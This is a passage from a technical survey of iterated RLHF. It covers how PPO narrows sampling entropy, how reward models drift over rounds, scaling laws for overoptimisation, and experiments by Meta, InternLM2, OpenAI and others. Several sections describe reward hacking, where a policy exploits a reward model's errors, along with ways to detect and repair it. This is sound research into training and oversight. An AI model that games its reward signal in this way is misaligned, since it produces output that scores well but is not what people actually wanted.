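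The advantage did not carry over consistently to general instructions. On the *AlpacaFarm* data, with GPT-4.1 nano as judge, moving the reference raised the win rate from 16.9% to 17.4% for a 0.5-billion-parameter model but lowered it from 52.8% to 49.2% for a 3-billion-parameter model. These experiments show that moving the reference need not make overoptimisation worse, but the reference was moved after policy-gradient training, so they don't establish that moving it is safe after rejection sampling.

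### How PPO narrows the next samples

Policy-gradient training usually lowers a policy's entropy, though not always. Consider an update that changes the log-probability of each response in proportion to its advantage A(y). For a small step of size η, the change in entropy is approximately

ΔH ≈ −η × Cov(ln π(y), A(y))

where Cov is the covariance over the policy's own responses. It is positive when likely responses tend to have high advantages, and the update then makes them likelier still. As *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) explains, entropy rises in the opposite case, when rare responses earn the rewards.

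In the three-answer example, by contrast, the best answers are rare at first, so best-of-10 raises the entropy from 0.36 to 0.92 nats, and PPO with the checkpoint as reference leaves it at 0.94. But if the penalty is weak and PPO continues until C dominates, the entropy falls almost to zero, so ten samples are nearly always ten copies of C.

Models are usually already more likely to choose the tokens that earn rewards. *ENVS* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which the covariance stayed positive throughout training with PPO, GRPO, RLOO and Reinforce++, another policy-gradient method. The narrowing compounds because each update samples from the policy that the previous update narrowed. In a run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), the entropy of a search agent's token choices fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

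Performance and entropy can be closely linked during such runs. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a fitted relation from earlier work:

performance = b − a × exp(H)

where H is the entropy and a and b are constants for a given setting. When H reaches zero, performance can rise no further than b − a. If this relation had applied to the search agent, the fall from 0.188 to 0.070 would have used up about 65% of the improvement available at the start.

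### When narrower samples matter

Low entropy is a problem only on prompts where the policy has settled on something other than the best answer. For example, two policies can each answer half of all questions correctly but benefit differently from repeated sampling. If the first has a 50% chance on every question, ten independent samples contain a correct answer 99.9% of the time. If the second always gets the same half right and the rest wrong, ten samples are no better than one, and the next rejection sampling step can't gain anything by choosing among them.

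PPO can make the policy's answers less varied even on questions where the policy has made no progress. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted distinct answers during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The model's answers became less varied even on questions it had never solved, although those questions contributed no gradient. The loss of variety was greater on these questions than on average.

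In Chaudhry's 2026 experiment, GRPO reduced how much selection could add. It raised the accuracy of a single sampled answer from 42.5% to between 70.1% and 77.1%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts hardly changed (98.0% before, 95.7% to 96.7% after). A verifier that picked a correct answer whenever one was present would have added about 55 points before GRPO but only 19 to 27 points afterwards. These figures are approximate because the 64-attempt test used only 100 of the 300 problems. Most of the reduction is desirable because it comes from better single answers.

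Other models lose more. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work in which GRPO improved single-sample accuracy but lowered the chance of finding a correct answer among many samples. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found that their models improved after DAPO across a wide range of sample counts, which they attribute to a different base model and to drawing more samples during training. They also found that starting with rejection sampling had less advantage over DAPO alone as the number of test samples grew. They suspect that reinforcing answers the model could already find made its later samples less varied, which would mean that rejection sampling can also cause narrowing.

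Better answers may not require a loss of variety. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) replaced a small share of a base model's choices with those of its RL-trained version. Single-sample accuracy reached 18.98%, close to the RL model's 19.77%, and the answers remained more varied than the RL model's.

Developers can restore variety before the next sampling step by raising the temperature, as Meta found necessary after RLHF, or by fine-tuning on a broader set of good responses. *ENVS* (2026) notes that supervised training pulls a policy's entropy towards that of its examples, which can be higher than the policy's own. In its tests on computer-use tasks, a model trained on varied verified solutions had higher entropy than the base model, while a model trained by reinforcement learning had lower entropy. Fine-tuning only on the best responses from a narrowed policy would not have this effect,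 which is another reason to pool samples from earlier versions.

Preserving entropy during PPO may also directly help the next training step. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) found that models trained with explicit entropy control performed better and remained easier to train on new tasks afterwards.

### An early test of both together

*WebGPT* (OpenAI, 2021) tested PPO and best-of-K selection separately and together. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 models on about 6,000 human demonstrations of answering questions with a text-based browser, then trained reward models on about 16,000 comparisons. PPO started from the fine-tuned model, which also served as the reference policy. For best-of-K selection, they sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers at inference time.

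Single answers from the largest fine-tuned model lost to its best-of-64 answers 68% of the time and to the PPO model's single answers 58% of the time. On a log-odds scale, these gains are 0.75 and 0.32. If they had added up, best-of-64 answers from the PPO model would have beaten the fine-tuned model's single answers about 75% of the time, but the combination was little better than best-of-64 without PPO. OpenAI left PPO out of its final system, whose answers people preferred to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

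The researchers offered four possible reasons why selection did better than PPO:

- Selection uses more computation for each answer.
- The web is unpredictable, and 64 attempts can visit many more sites before the reward model judges what they found.
- The reward model had learned mostly from answers by fine-tuned models and best-of-K selection, so it may have been harder to exploit by selection than by PPO.
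- PPO needs careful tuning, while selection does not.

They gave two reasons why the combination added so little. Both methods optimised against the same reward model, which PPO in particular could easily overoptimise. PPO also lowered the policy's entropy, so its 64 attempts varied less.

They suggested training the policy for best-of-K selection, an idea that *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) later developed. With a verifier, the objective is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single sample is correct. Its derivative with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 10, this is 6.3 on a prompt the policy solves 5% of the time and 0.02 on one it solves half the time. Training therefore concentrates on prompts where all ten samples often fail, and gains little from making an already likely answer more likely.

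### What this implies for alternating the steps

The *WebGPT* result counts specifically against running PPO and then selecting from its samples with an unchanged reward model. If the answers selected after PPO are no better than those selected before it, they won't be better training examples either.

The OpenAI experiment is much weaker evidence about alternation as Meta practised it. Selection at answering time leaves the policy unchanged, so the 68% win rate doesn't measure rejection sampling fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model would have to answer in one attempt, without visiting dozens of sites and choosing with hindsight. In *AlpacaFarm*, fine-tuning on selected answers kept only a small part of the gain from selection. PPO produced better single answers in the OpenAI experiment, and the researchers found it useful when computation at answering time was limited.

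The experiment also used one reward model throughout, whereas a full round of RLHF retrains it on responses from the latest policy. Retraining addresses the first suspected cause, overoptimisation of a shared reward model, but not the second, because a new reward model can only select from the samples the policy produces.

A similar experiment, published a few months later, gave mixed results. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, a question-answering system that quotes its evidence. Its developers used a different policy-gradient method from PPO, with a KL penalty towards the SFT model. Human raters judged whether each answer was plausible and supported by its quotation:

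| Model and selection | Short factual questions | Questions needing explanations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| SFT, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 or 16 | 74.8% | 66.9% |

On the factual questions, selection added 29.6 points to the SFT model but only 13.9 to the RL model, which finished behind. On the explanatory questions, selection added about 21 points to each, and the RL model stayed ahead. Neither final difference is conclusive, with only 115 and 121 questions and margins of error of 6 to 7 points on each figure. But on the explanatory questions the RL model used 16 samples per question instead of 64. If that pattern held during training, a policy-gradient step could reduce the number of samples needed in the next round of rejection sampling, even where it did not improve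 the selected answers.

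## What happens to the reward model from round to round

Over several rounds of RLHF, a reward model can drift in three ways, each of which needs a different remedy. Its scores become less accurate when the policy starts to write answers unlike those in the training pairs. Retraining can change the scale of the scores even if their order stays the same. And as the policy improves, annotators find its answers harder to tell apart, so their labels become noisier.

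### Unfamiliar answers

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy can move before a fixed reward model stops being a useful guide. They used d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and R for the gain in gold score. One formula fitted best-of-K selection and another fitted PPO:

Best-of-K: R = d × (α − β × d)

PPO: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. For best-of-K, α is the initial gain per unit of d, while for PPO it is the gain at d = 1. In both, β sets how quickly the gain per unit shrinks as d grows. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to the reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers. Ordinary noise in the scores lowers α, because it wastes the same share of the optimisation at every distance.

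The best-of-K curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the PPO curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). With constants invented for illustration, the curves look like this:

| | Best-of-K, α = 1, β = 0.2 | PPO, α = 1, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 nats (K of about 1,400) | 20 nats |
| Gold score at the peak | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| KL divergence where the whole gain has gone | 25 nats | 148 nats |

The researchers chose the best-of-K formula using data up to K = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to K = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The PPO formula is less reliable near 0 nats, where it implies an infinitely steep gain.

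Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they stayed useful further from the initial policy. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, while training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-K to reach the same score. A developer who runs both methods in one round therefore can't estimate the risk of overoptimisation by adding their divergences and reading the total off a single curve. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the trained reward model's score, though PPO started with a larger gap between the two scores and its gold score peaked higher.

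### What later work confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the PPO curve in DPO and related methods, which train no separate reward model. It measured quality by GPT-4's judgements, and the PPO formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) likewise describes initial improvement followed by decline as the usual result of optimising a fixed reward model.

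The bound that Aouad and colleagues proved in 2026 levels off as the policy moves away, whereas Gao and colleagues' curves turn downward.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) showed that a reward model can remain wrong about the current policy's answers even with unlimited comparisons from the SFT model. This can happen when the reward model is too simple to match human judgement on all answers. Training then finds the best fit for the SFT model's answers, which is generally not the best fit for the answers the policy writes later.

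For example, suppose longer answers are better up to 300 words and worse beyond that, but the SFT model rarely writes more than 250. A simple reward model will learn that longer is better, and training it on a million more pairs from the SFT model won't correct this.

Ackermann and colleagues correct for this by reweighting the old pairs. Each pair's loss is multiplied by

w = [π(A | x) × π(B | x)] / [π_SFT(A | x) × π_SFT(B | x)]

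where π is the current policy and A and B are the two answers. Pairs that the current policy is likely to write then count for more. Ideally the developer would retrain the reward model after every policy update, but that costs too much, so they retrain it at intervals. The method beat standard PPO on summarisation and chatbot tasks without any new labels.

The weights can become extreme. If the log-probability of each answer in a pair has risen by 1 nat, the pair counts 7.4 times as much, and if each has risen by 5 nats, it counts about 22,000 times as much. A few pairs can then dominate the training, so developers may need to flatten the weights, which makes the correction less complete. Reweighting also can't help with kinds of answers that no old pair contains.

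Other methods update the reward model while the policy trains. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts it to the policy's latest responses during PPO, which sped up training and improved results on new prompts. *Cooper* (2025) trains the policy and the reward model together, using rule-based checks to identify correct answers, and reports less reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors. Neither method collects new human judgements during training, so neither can show that people dislike something the policy has only just started doing.

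### What a new reward model can recover

Gao and colleagues also used their PPO formula to estimate the benefit of retraining on fresh preferences. Suppose k rounds each move the policy by d/k, and each new reward model is as reliable near its starting policy as the first one was. The total gain is then

k × (d/k) × (α − β × ln(d/k)) = d × (α − β × ln d + β × ln k)

Retraining therefore adds β × d × ln k to the gain. In the PPO example above, covering the distance to the peak in two rounds instead of one would raise the gain from 1.79 to 3.03. The α term stays the same, because when a new reward model is trained on equally noisy labels, the same share of the optimisation goes to noise.

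The formula can't hold for very many rounds, since it implies unlimited improvement. It also assumes that d adds up from round to round, which was roughly true of PPO in these experiments but isn't true of rejection sampling. One best-of-10 selection moves the policy by d = 1.18, but two in succession, with the same ranking of answers, move it by 1.90 rather than 2.37.

### The scale of the scores

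Best-of-K depends only on the order of the scores, so a new reward model that doubles every score selects the same winners. PPO with a KL penalty is different. If the developer multiplies all rewards by c, the objective becomes

c × r − β × KL = c × (r − (β/c) × KL)

The factor c in front doesn't change which policy is best, so doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β.

The earlier example, with three answers whose rewards were 0, 1 and 2, illustrates the size of this effect. With β = 1 and the original model as reference, the best policy gives the top answer, C, 6% of the time and lies 0.12 nats from the original. If a retrained reward model scores the same answers 0, 2 and 4, the best policy gives C 26% of the time and lies 0.92 nats away. The policy moves about seven times as far, even though neither the order of the answers nor anyone's opinion of them has changed.

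Gao and colleagues expected rescaling the reward to make no difference to their PPO runs because their optimiser, Adam, cancels any constant factor in the gradient. But most of those runs had no KL penalty. When there is a penalty, rescaling the reward changes the balance between the two, which Adam can't cancel.

A change of scale can also make the value network's predictions wrong. If a developer keeps the value network from the previous round and the new scores are 2 points higher on average, almost every response will at first score higher than the network predicts. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a family of language models, reports a procedure that would avoid this. Before starting PPO, the developers initialised the value network from the reward model and trained it for 50 iterations with the policy frozen.

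### Whitening

Meta standardised the scores for Llama 2-Chat before applying the KL penalty. Its reward models produced values between 0 and 1, so Meta first converted each value R back to an unbounded score, ln(R / (1 − R)). This widened the gap between 0.90 and 0.99 from 0.09 to 2.4. Meta then whitened the scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Touvron and colleagues say this made training more stable and kept the reward in balance with the penalty.

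If a new reward model doubles every score, the standard deviation doubles too, so the whitened scores stay the same. A given β then has a similar meaning in every round. Whitening doesn't correct a wrong ranking or remove offsets that vary from prompt to prompt.

Normalizing the scores can also exaggerate small differences. Suppose the policy's answers become more alike and the standard deviation of their raw scores falls from 2 to 1. If the developer divides each batch's scores by that batch's own standard deviation, a one-point difference in raw score now counts as 1 instead of 0.5. PPO will then optimize for small differences as strongly as it once did for large ones, even when the small differences are only noise.

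Whitening also leaves the shape of the distribution unchanged, and Meta found that shape can change a lot with little change in accuracy. The team had tried adding a margin m to the reward model's loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m)

The margin was larger when annotators had expressed a stronger preference. With a margin of 3, a pair whose scores already differ by 3 still has a loss of 0.69, compared with 0.05 without the margin, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. In Meta's tests, a small margin raised average accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0% and a large one to 62.9%. But the scores split into high and low clusters, more strongly with the larger margin. Touvron and colleagues therefore recommended more work on calibration, because PPO can be sensitive to changes in the reward distribution. Their tests compared loss functions rather than successive rounds, but a retrained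 reward model could cause the same problem.

While training the reward model, the InternLM2 team kept its scores between −5 and 5 by adding a penalty proportional to −[ln(x + 5) + ln(5 − x)] for each score x, which grows without limit as x approaches either bound. They report that this avoids adjusting PPO's settings for each new reward model. However, the penalty limits only the range of the scores. Most scores could still fall between −1 and 1 for one reward model and between −4 and 4 for the next, which would make the same β four times weaker in effect.

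### Pairs that are harder to judge

Meta collected human preferences for Llama 2-Chat in 14 weekly batches. The first batch contained 5,561 comparisons and the last contained 249,356. The last three made up 45% of the total. Touvron and colleagues attribute the growth to hiring more annotators and to annotators becoming faster with practice. The answers also grew longer, from an average of 159 tokens to 259.

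Over the same period, the share of pairs that annotators rated "negligibly better/unsure" rose sharply and the share rated "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the models improving, so that annotators increasingly had to choose between two good answers. Meta also asked annotators to begin with simple prompts and move on to harder ones, so later batches were a different test from earlier ones.

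Close pairs are also harder for the reward model. The second column below gives the accuracy of Meta's helpfulness reward model on its own test set for each rating. The other columns show how a change in the mix of ratings would affect average accuracy, using invented shares:

| Annotators' rating | Accuracy | Share in an early batch | Share in a late batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 25% | 10% |
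| Better | 67.5% | 25% | 20% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 25% | 30% |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 54.7% | 25% | 40% |
| Average accuracy | | 66.0% | 61.7% |

Average accuracy falls by about 4 points even though the reward model is as accurate as before on every kind of pair. A developer who sees accuracy fall on fresh pairs should therefore compare accuracy on pairs with the same rating. If accuracy has also fallen on the "significantly better" pairs, unfamiliar answers are the more likely cause.

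Pairs of answers that are close in quality need many more labels. It takes roughly seven independent judgements to distinguish an 80% preference for one answer from an even split at the usual 95% confidence level, and about 380 to distinguish a 55% preference. A reward model can pool evidence from many similar pairs, but it still needs far more data to learn the small differences that remain in late rounds. The accuracy of Meta's reward models was still rising with the amount of data when collection ended.

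Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most. This is reasonable for a single selection, because choosing the slightly worse of two good answers does little harm. But in late rounds, most of the remaining improvement may come from small differences between answers.

Noise also does more damage when answers are close in quality. In Gao and colleagues' toy model of noisy scores, the share of a high score that reflects true quality is

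Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

When quality and noise have equal variances, half of any gain in score is real. If the policy's answers become more alike, so that the standard deviation of their quality halves while the noise stays the same, the real share falls to 0.25 / 1.25, or one fifth. This is a reason to doubt the repeated-retraining formula's assumption that α stays constant from round to round.

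### Fresh preferences and old ones

Collecting preferences on the latest model's answers is the most direct way to deal with answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Meta drew the two answers in each pair from different model variants and varied the temperature, which made the pairs more diverse. It also held out 1,000 examples from every batch as a test set.

Fresh preferences take time to collect. The InternLM2 team ran three rounds, each using all the human preferences available when the experiment started, but these might not have included any for the current round's answers. A policy can also change a lot during a single PPO run, after the annotators have finished. And if the policy's answers are nearly identical, annotators have no better answer to choose. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that errors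 in the reward model can build up and become hard to correct once the policy stops producing varied answers.

Meta kept its preference data from earlier rounds and the public datasets it had started with. It trained the helpfulness reward model on all of its helpfulness data plus an equal amount drawn from its safety data and the public datasets. Touvron and colleagues saw no harm from the public data and thought it might help prevent reward hacking. In the simulated four-round experiment in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, combining the preferences from every round worked much better than the alternatives.

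Old pairs probably help because they contain mistakes that the current policy no longer makes. Without them, a new reward model might overrate those mistakes, and PPO could bring them back. Ackermann and colleagues' argument implies that old pairs also have a drawback. If the reward model can't fit everything, they make it less accurate on the policy's current answers by pulling it towards answers the policy has stopped writing. Meta's growing batches limited this effect, since recent comparisons outnumbered early ones.

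### Repairing a reward hack between rounds

The InternLM2 team added a quicker way to fix specific errors in the reward model. After each round of PPO, they looked for ways the policy had exploited the reward model. They then built preference pairs from answers the policy gave early and late in the PPO run, chosen to highlight each exploit, and added them to the reward model's training data. According to the technical report, 20 to 100 pairs were enough to largely prevent a given exploit.

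That is very few compared with the 2.4 million pairs in the full training set. It may be enough because an exploit is usually obvious and repetitive, so a few examples show it clearly. The team published no before-and-after measurements of these repairs. The method also depends on someone noticing the exploit, so it is better suited to a strange repeated phrase than to a slight bias towards confident answers.

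For the less obvious errors, the team used a slower process in which professional annotators compared answers from the SFT model and from early and late stages of PPO. These comparisons include the high-scoring answers where overoptimisation is most likely, which a dataset drawn only from the SFT model would mostly miss.

### Old winners chosen by an outdated reward model

A new reward model corrects PPO's rewards immediately, because it scores every response during PPO training. Rejection sampling can preserve old errors for longer if the developer reuses responses that earlier reward models ranked highest, as Meta may have done from V4 onwards.

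Rejection sampling keeps the highest-scoring samples, so responses that the reward model overrates are more common among the winners than among ordinary samples. Suppose the first reward model overrates long answers. The highest-scoring of 10 samples will then often be the longest, and a dataset of winners from earlier rounds will be full of long answers. If a later reward model has corrected the bias, fine-tuning on those old winners teaches the policy to favor long answers again, and PPO has to undo this.

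A developer can avoid this by scoring the old samples again with the newest reward model. Scoring takes much less compute than generating new answers, but the developer must have kept all K samples for each prompt. A developer who kept only the winner can discard it if its new score is low, but can't recover a better answer that the old reward model ranked lower. The new reward model must also be accurate on answers from old policies, which is another reason to keep old preference pairs in its training data.

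### A second reward model as a check

Touvron and colleagues at Meta watched for overoptimisation by scoring their models with a second, more general reward model trained on public preference datasets. If the main reward model's scores had risen while the second one's fell, the policy would probably have been exploiting the main one. They saw no such divergence and suggested that their repeated updates may have helped prevent it.

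This evidence is useful but limited, because the two reward models were not fully independent. Meta's main reward models had also trained on public preference data, so any bias in that data could affect both. If the people who labelled it tended to prefer long answers, both scores would rise as the policy's answers grew longer. As a check that doesn't depend on another reward model, Meta also had people rate answers on a seven-point scale and found that its reward scores rose with the ratings.

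Developers can also use several reward models during training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested optimising the lowest score that any round's reward model gave an answer, so that an error in one model would not be enough to earn a high reward. This requires the models' scores to be on comparable scales. If one model's scores lie around 1 and another's around 12, the lowest score always comes from the first, and the second has no influence.

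### Pessimistic reward models

A pessimistic reward model gives low scores to answers that the preference data don't clearly support. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) train one by using rejection sampling to look for overrated answers. The SFT model generates up to 128 answers to a prompt, and the current reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Training then lowers the winner's score relative to a reference answer's, while the usual loss on the preference pairs keeps the reward model consistent with the human labels. If the preference data support a winner's high score, lowering it would make the reward model worse at predicting the labels, so the score stays high.

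They tested the method on summarisation with 1-billion-parameter models, using another language model to compare the results with human-written summaries. Selecting the best of 64 samples won 39.2% of comparisons with the pessimistic reward model and 32.0% with an ordinary one. PPO gave these results:

| Reward model | With KL penalty: win rate | KL (nats) | Without KL penalty: win rate | KL (nats) |
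|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, PPO ruined the policy when it used the ordinary reward model but not when it used the pessimistic one. A large KL divergence is dangerous when the reward model overrates answers far from the reference policy, but it is not harmful in itself, since the policy trained with the pessimistic model was still good at 114 nats from the reference. The distance at which quality peaks therefore depends on how the developer trained the reward model, which limits how far Gao and colleagues' curves apply.

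The pessimistic reward model did not clearly produce a better policy. The policy's best win rate was only 0.6 points above that of ordinary PPO with a penalty. The gap was larger on a second task, writing positive film reviews, where the scores for positive sentiment were 98.3 and 91.8.

The theoretical guarantee covers only policies whose answers are well represented in the preference data. A pessimistic reward model may therefore undervalue a new kind of answer that people would like. Collecting new comparisons each round could supply the missing evidence, but Xu and colleagues trained on a fixed dataset and didn't test this.

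### Whether one reward model suits both methods

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that the best reward model for selecting answers can be a poor one for PPO. This matters to a developer who alternates rejection sampling and PPO, because they will naturally use the same reward model for both. The benchmark gives a reward model several answers to a prompt, usually one right and three wrong, and checks whether the right one scores highest. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance at choosing the best of 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly available model.

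They then ran PPO on the same policy with 17 of the reward models. The PPO prompts came from Tulu, a collection of preference pairs. Skywork is another such collection. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 on the tasks used to evaluate the PPO runs. Four of the results show the pattern.

| Reward model built from | Preference data | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
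| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so only comparisons within a column are valid. The reward model in the bottom row was the best of the 17 at selection, but using it for PPO barely improved the policy. The reward model in the second row was much worse at selection, but using it for PPO produced nearly the best policy.

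Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. PPO worked well when the reward model came from the same family of models as the policy and had trained on prompts like those used in PPO. A moderate difference in the scale of scores, which would affect PPO but not selection, doesn't explain the gap. The gap remained when the researchers lowered β from 0.05 to 0.0325, which is equivalent to multiplying every score by 1.54.

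The original RewardBench has the same problem. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, higher scores on it correlated with worse results after RLHF. The WebGPT researchers had also suspected that their reward model was harder to exploit by selecting among samples than by PPO.

Meta's practice of building its reward models from its own chat checkpoints fits Malik and colleagues' advice. But Malik and colleagues' results conflict with Touvron and colleagues' view that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model directly improves Llama 2-Chat. Among the reward models that matched the policy well, benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, while the results after PPO stayed between 59.5 and 60.7. A more accurate reward model may therefore help the rejection sampling step more than it helps PPO, as long as the one used for PPO is reasonably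 accurate and matches the policy.

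## Whether the policy keeps improving over rounds

In most experiments, collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model improves the policy for the first two or three rounds, and then the gains shrink. The total improvement depends on how much preference data the developer keeps and which weights each new round starts from.

### A simulation of four rounds

Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi tested these choices in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They started with a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that had been through SFT. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model picked the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model on these preferences, with 70 million parameters in most runs and 160 million in others, then ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it. They ran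 four rounds, with eight random seeds in nearly every setting, and used the gold model to score the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions.

The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.0001, so a policy 200 nats from the reference lost 0.02 points of reward. This was too small to prevent overoptimisation. In the first round, the gold score rose and then collapsed, falling below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the SFT model.

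The researchers then varied three parts of the procedure:

| Choice | Options | Result by the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data for the reward model | The latest round's pairs, all rounds' pairs, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds' pairs worked best |
| Reward for PPO | The newest reward model, the average or the lowest of all rounds' scores, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference with 70-million-parameter reward models |
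| Starting point for PPO | The SFT model, the last round's policy, or a blend of weights | The SFT model was the most robust |

When PPO restarted from the SFT model each time, the fourth-round policies still had positive gold scores at distances where the first-round policy had collapsed. The trained reward model's scores also moved closer to the gold scores from round to round, although a small gap remained after the fourth.

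Combining reward models helped more when the models were larger. At 160 million parameters per model, using the average or lowest score gave results close to those from pooling all the preference data. But every round's reward model must then score every response, so PPO takes more compute with each round.

The study used small models, and its gold reward model applied the same standard to every pair in every round. Human annotators find pairs harder to judge as the policy improves, so gains might shrink sooner in practice. The study also used PPO alone, so it can't show whether a rejection sampling step would help a policy recover from overoptimisation or make the overoptimisation worse.

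### Why pooling the preferences helped

By the fourth round, the pooled dataset had 4,000 comparisons, while the fixed-size sample still had 1,000. The sample contained the same mixture of old and new pairs, yet training on it worked only slightly better than training on the latest 1,000 pairs alone. Pooling therefore seems to have helped mostly by providing more data. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, so extra pairs could improve these reward models a lot. A developer with a million comparisons might gain much less from keeping the oldest ones.

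Fresh pairs also helped when the amount of data stayed the same. In one setting, the reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 pairs and PPO always restarted from the SFT model. The fourth round therefore differed from the first only in which policy had written the pairs, yet it did much better. This setting used four seeds while the others used eight, but an older experiment with human judges found a similar effect.

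In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) retrained the reward models and policies for an early Anthropic assistant roughly every week on fresh human comparisons. In each cycle, they used the best policy so far to collect new comparisons, added these to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. To make up for the variety lost through RLHF, they collected responses from several checkpoints at once.

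The team then trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings and equal amounts of preference data. The first policy's reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of responses by early models. The second policy's reward model learned from about 15,000 of those comparisons, plus 15,000 involving best-of-K responses and 15,000 involving responses by RLHF policies from earlier cycles. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence that comparisons of better responses improve a policy more than the same number of comparisons of weak ones, though the experiment tested only helpfulness and didn't separate the effects of best-of-K and RLHF responses. Bai and colleagues didn't publish the gain from each weekly cycle, so their results don't show when improvement slows.

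### Restarting or continuing

A policy that continues from the last round keeps what it learned, including its mistakes. Wolf and colleagues compared continuing with restarting from the SFT model, using the fixed-size sample of preferences for both. The restarted policies improved in every round. The continued policies overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score that did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. The researchers attribute this partly to falling entropy.

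They also tried a compromise, in which each round starts from a blend of the last round's first and final weights:

new start = (1 − η) × last start + η × last end

With η = 0, each round starts from the original policy, and with η = 1, it starts from the policy the previous round produced. Blended policies improved steadily on average, especially with the larger reward model, but they remained worse than the restarted ones, and blending did not restore performance in the runs that had overoptimised most.

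This experiment tested continuing under harsh conditions, because each policy carried on from the end of a long PPO run with almost no KL penalty, when its quality had often already collapsed. A developer who stopped PPO near peak quality would start the next round from a much better policy. Restarting also has a drawback, since PPO must rediscover the same improvements in every round. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how much the policy can improve.

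Continuing can work well if the reward model never falls far behind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, using a reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro in place of human judges. One method restarted both the policy and its own reward model after every 25,600 comparisons and trained them on all the data so far. Another updated both continuously, with two policy updates for each batch of 64 comparisons. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, PPO ran for thousands of steps before the reward model changed.

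Even with such frequent updates, earlier versions of the continuous method eventually collapsed. Going back to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate helped, but at the expense of quality. Asghari and colleagues solved the problem by changing the weight on each response's gradient. For a response A compared with a response B, the weight became

P(A preferred to B) − 1/2 + ε

where ε is a small positive number and the reward model supplies the probability. Over ordinary fresh samples, a constant like ε would average out, just as a baseline does. But this method trained partly on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 samples, so the constant did affect the average update.

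With this change and a rule for choosing the most informative pairs to label, the continuous method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a single round of RLHF with 200,000. The policy's starting point may therefore matter less than how far PPO moves it before the next correction. Frequent corrections are easy with a simulated judge, but human annotators would have to supply new labels throughout training.

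### Why the gains flatten

Wolf and colleagues report that most of their methods gained little after the third round. They ran only four rounds, so this finding is based only on the change from the third to the fourth. They link the small gains to the shrinking gap between the trained and gold reward models, which left fewer errors for another round to correct.

The size of the batches may be another reason. With 1,000 new comparisons in every round, the second round doubles the pooled data, but the fourth adds only a third. If quality rises with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, the fourth round's extra data are worth

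ln(4/3) / ln 2 = 0.42

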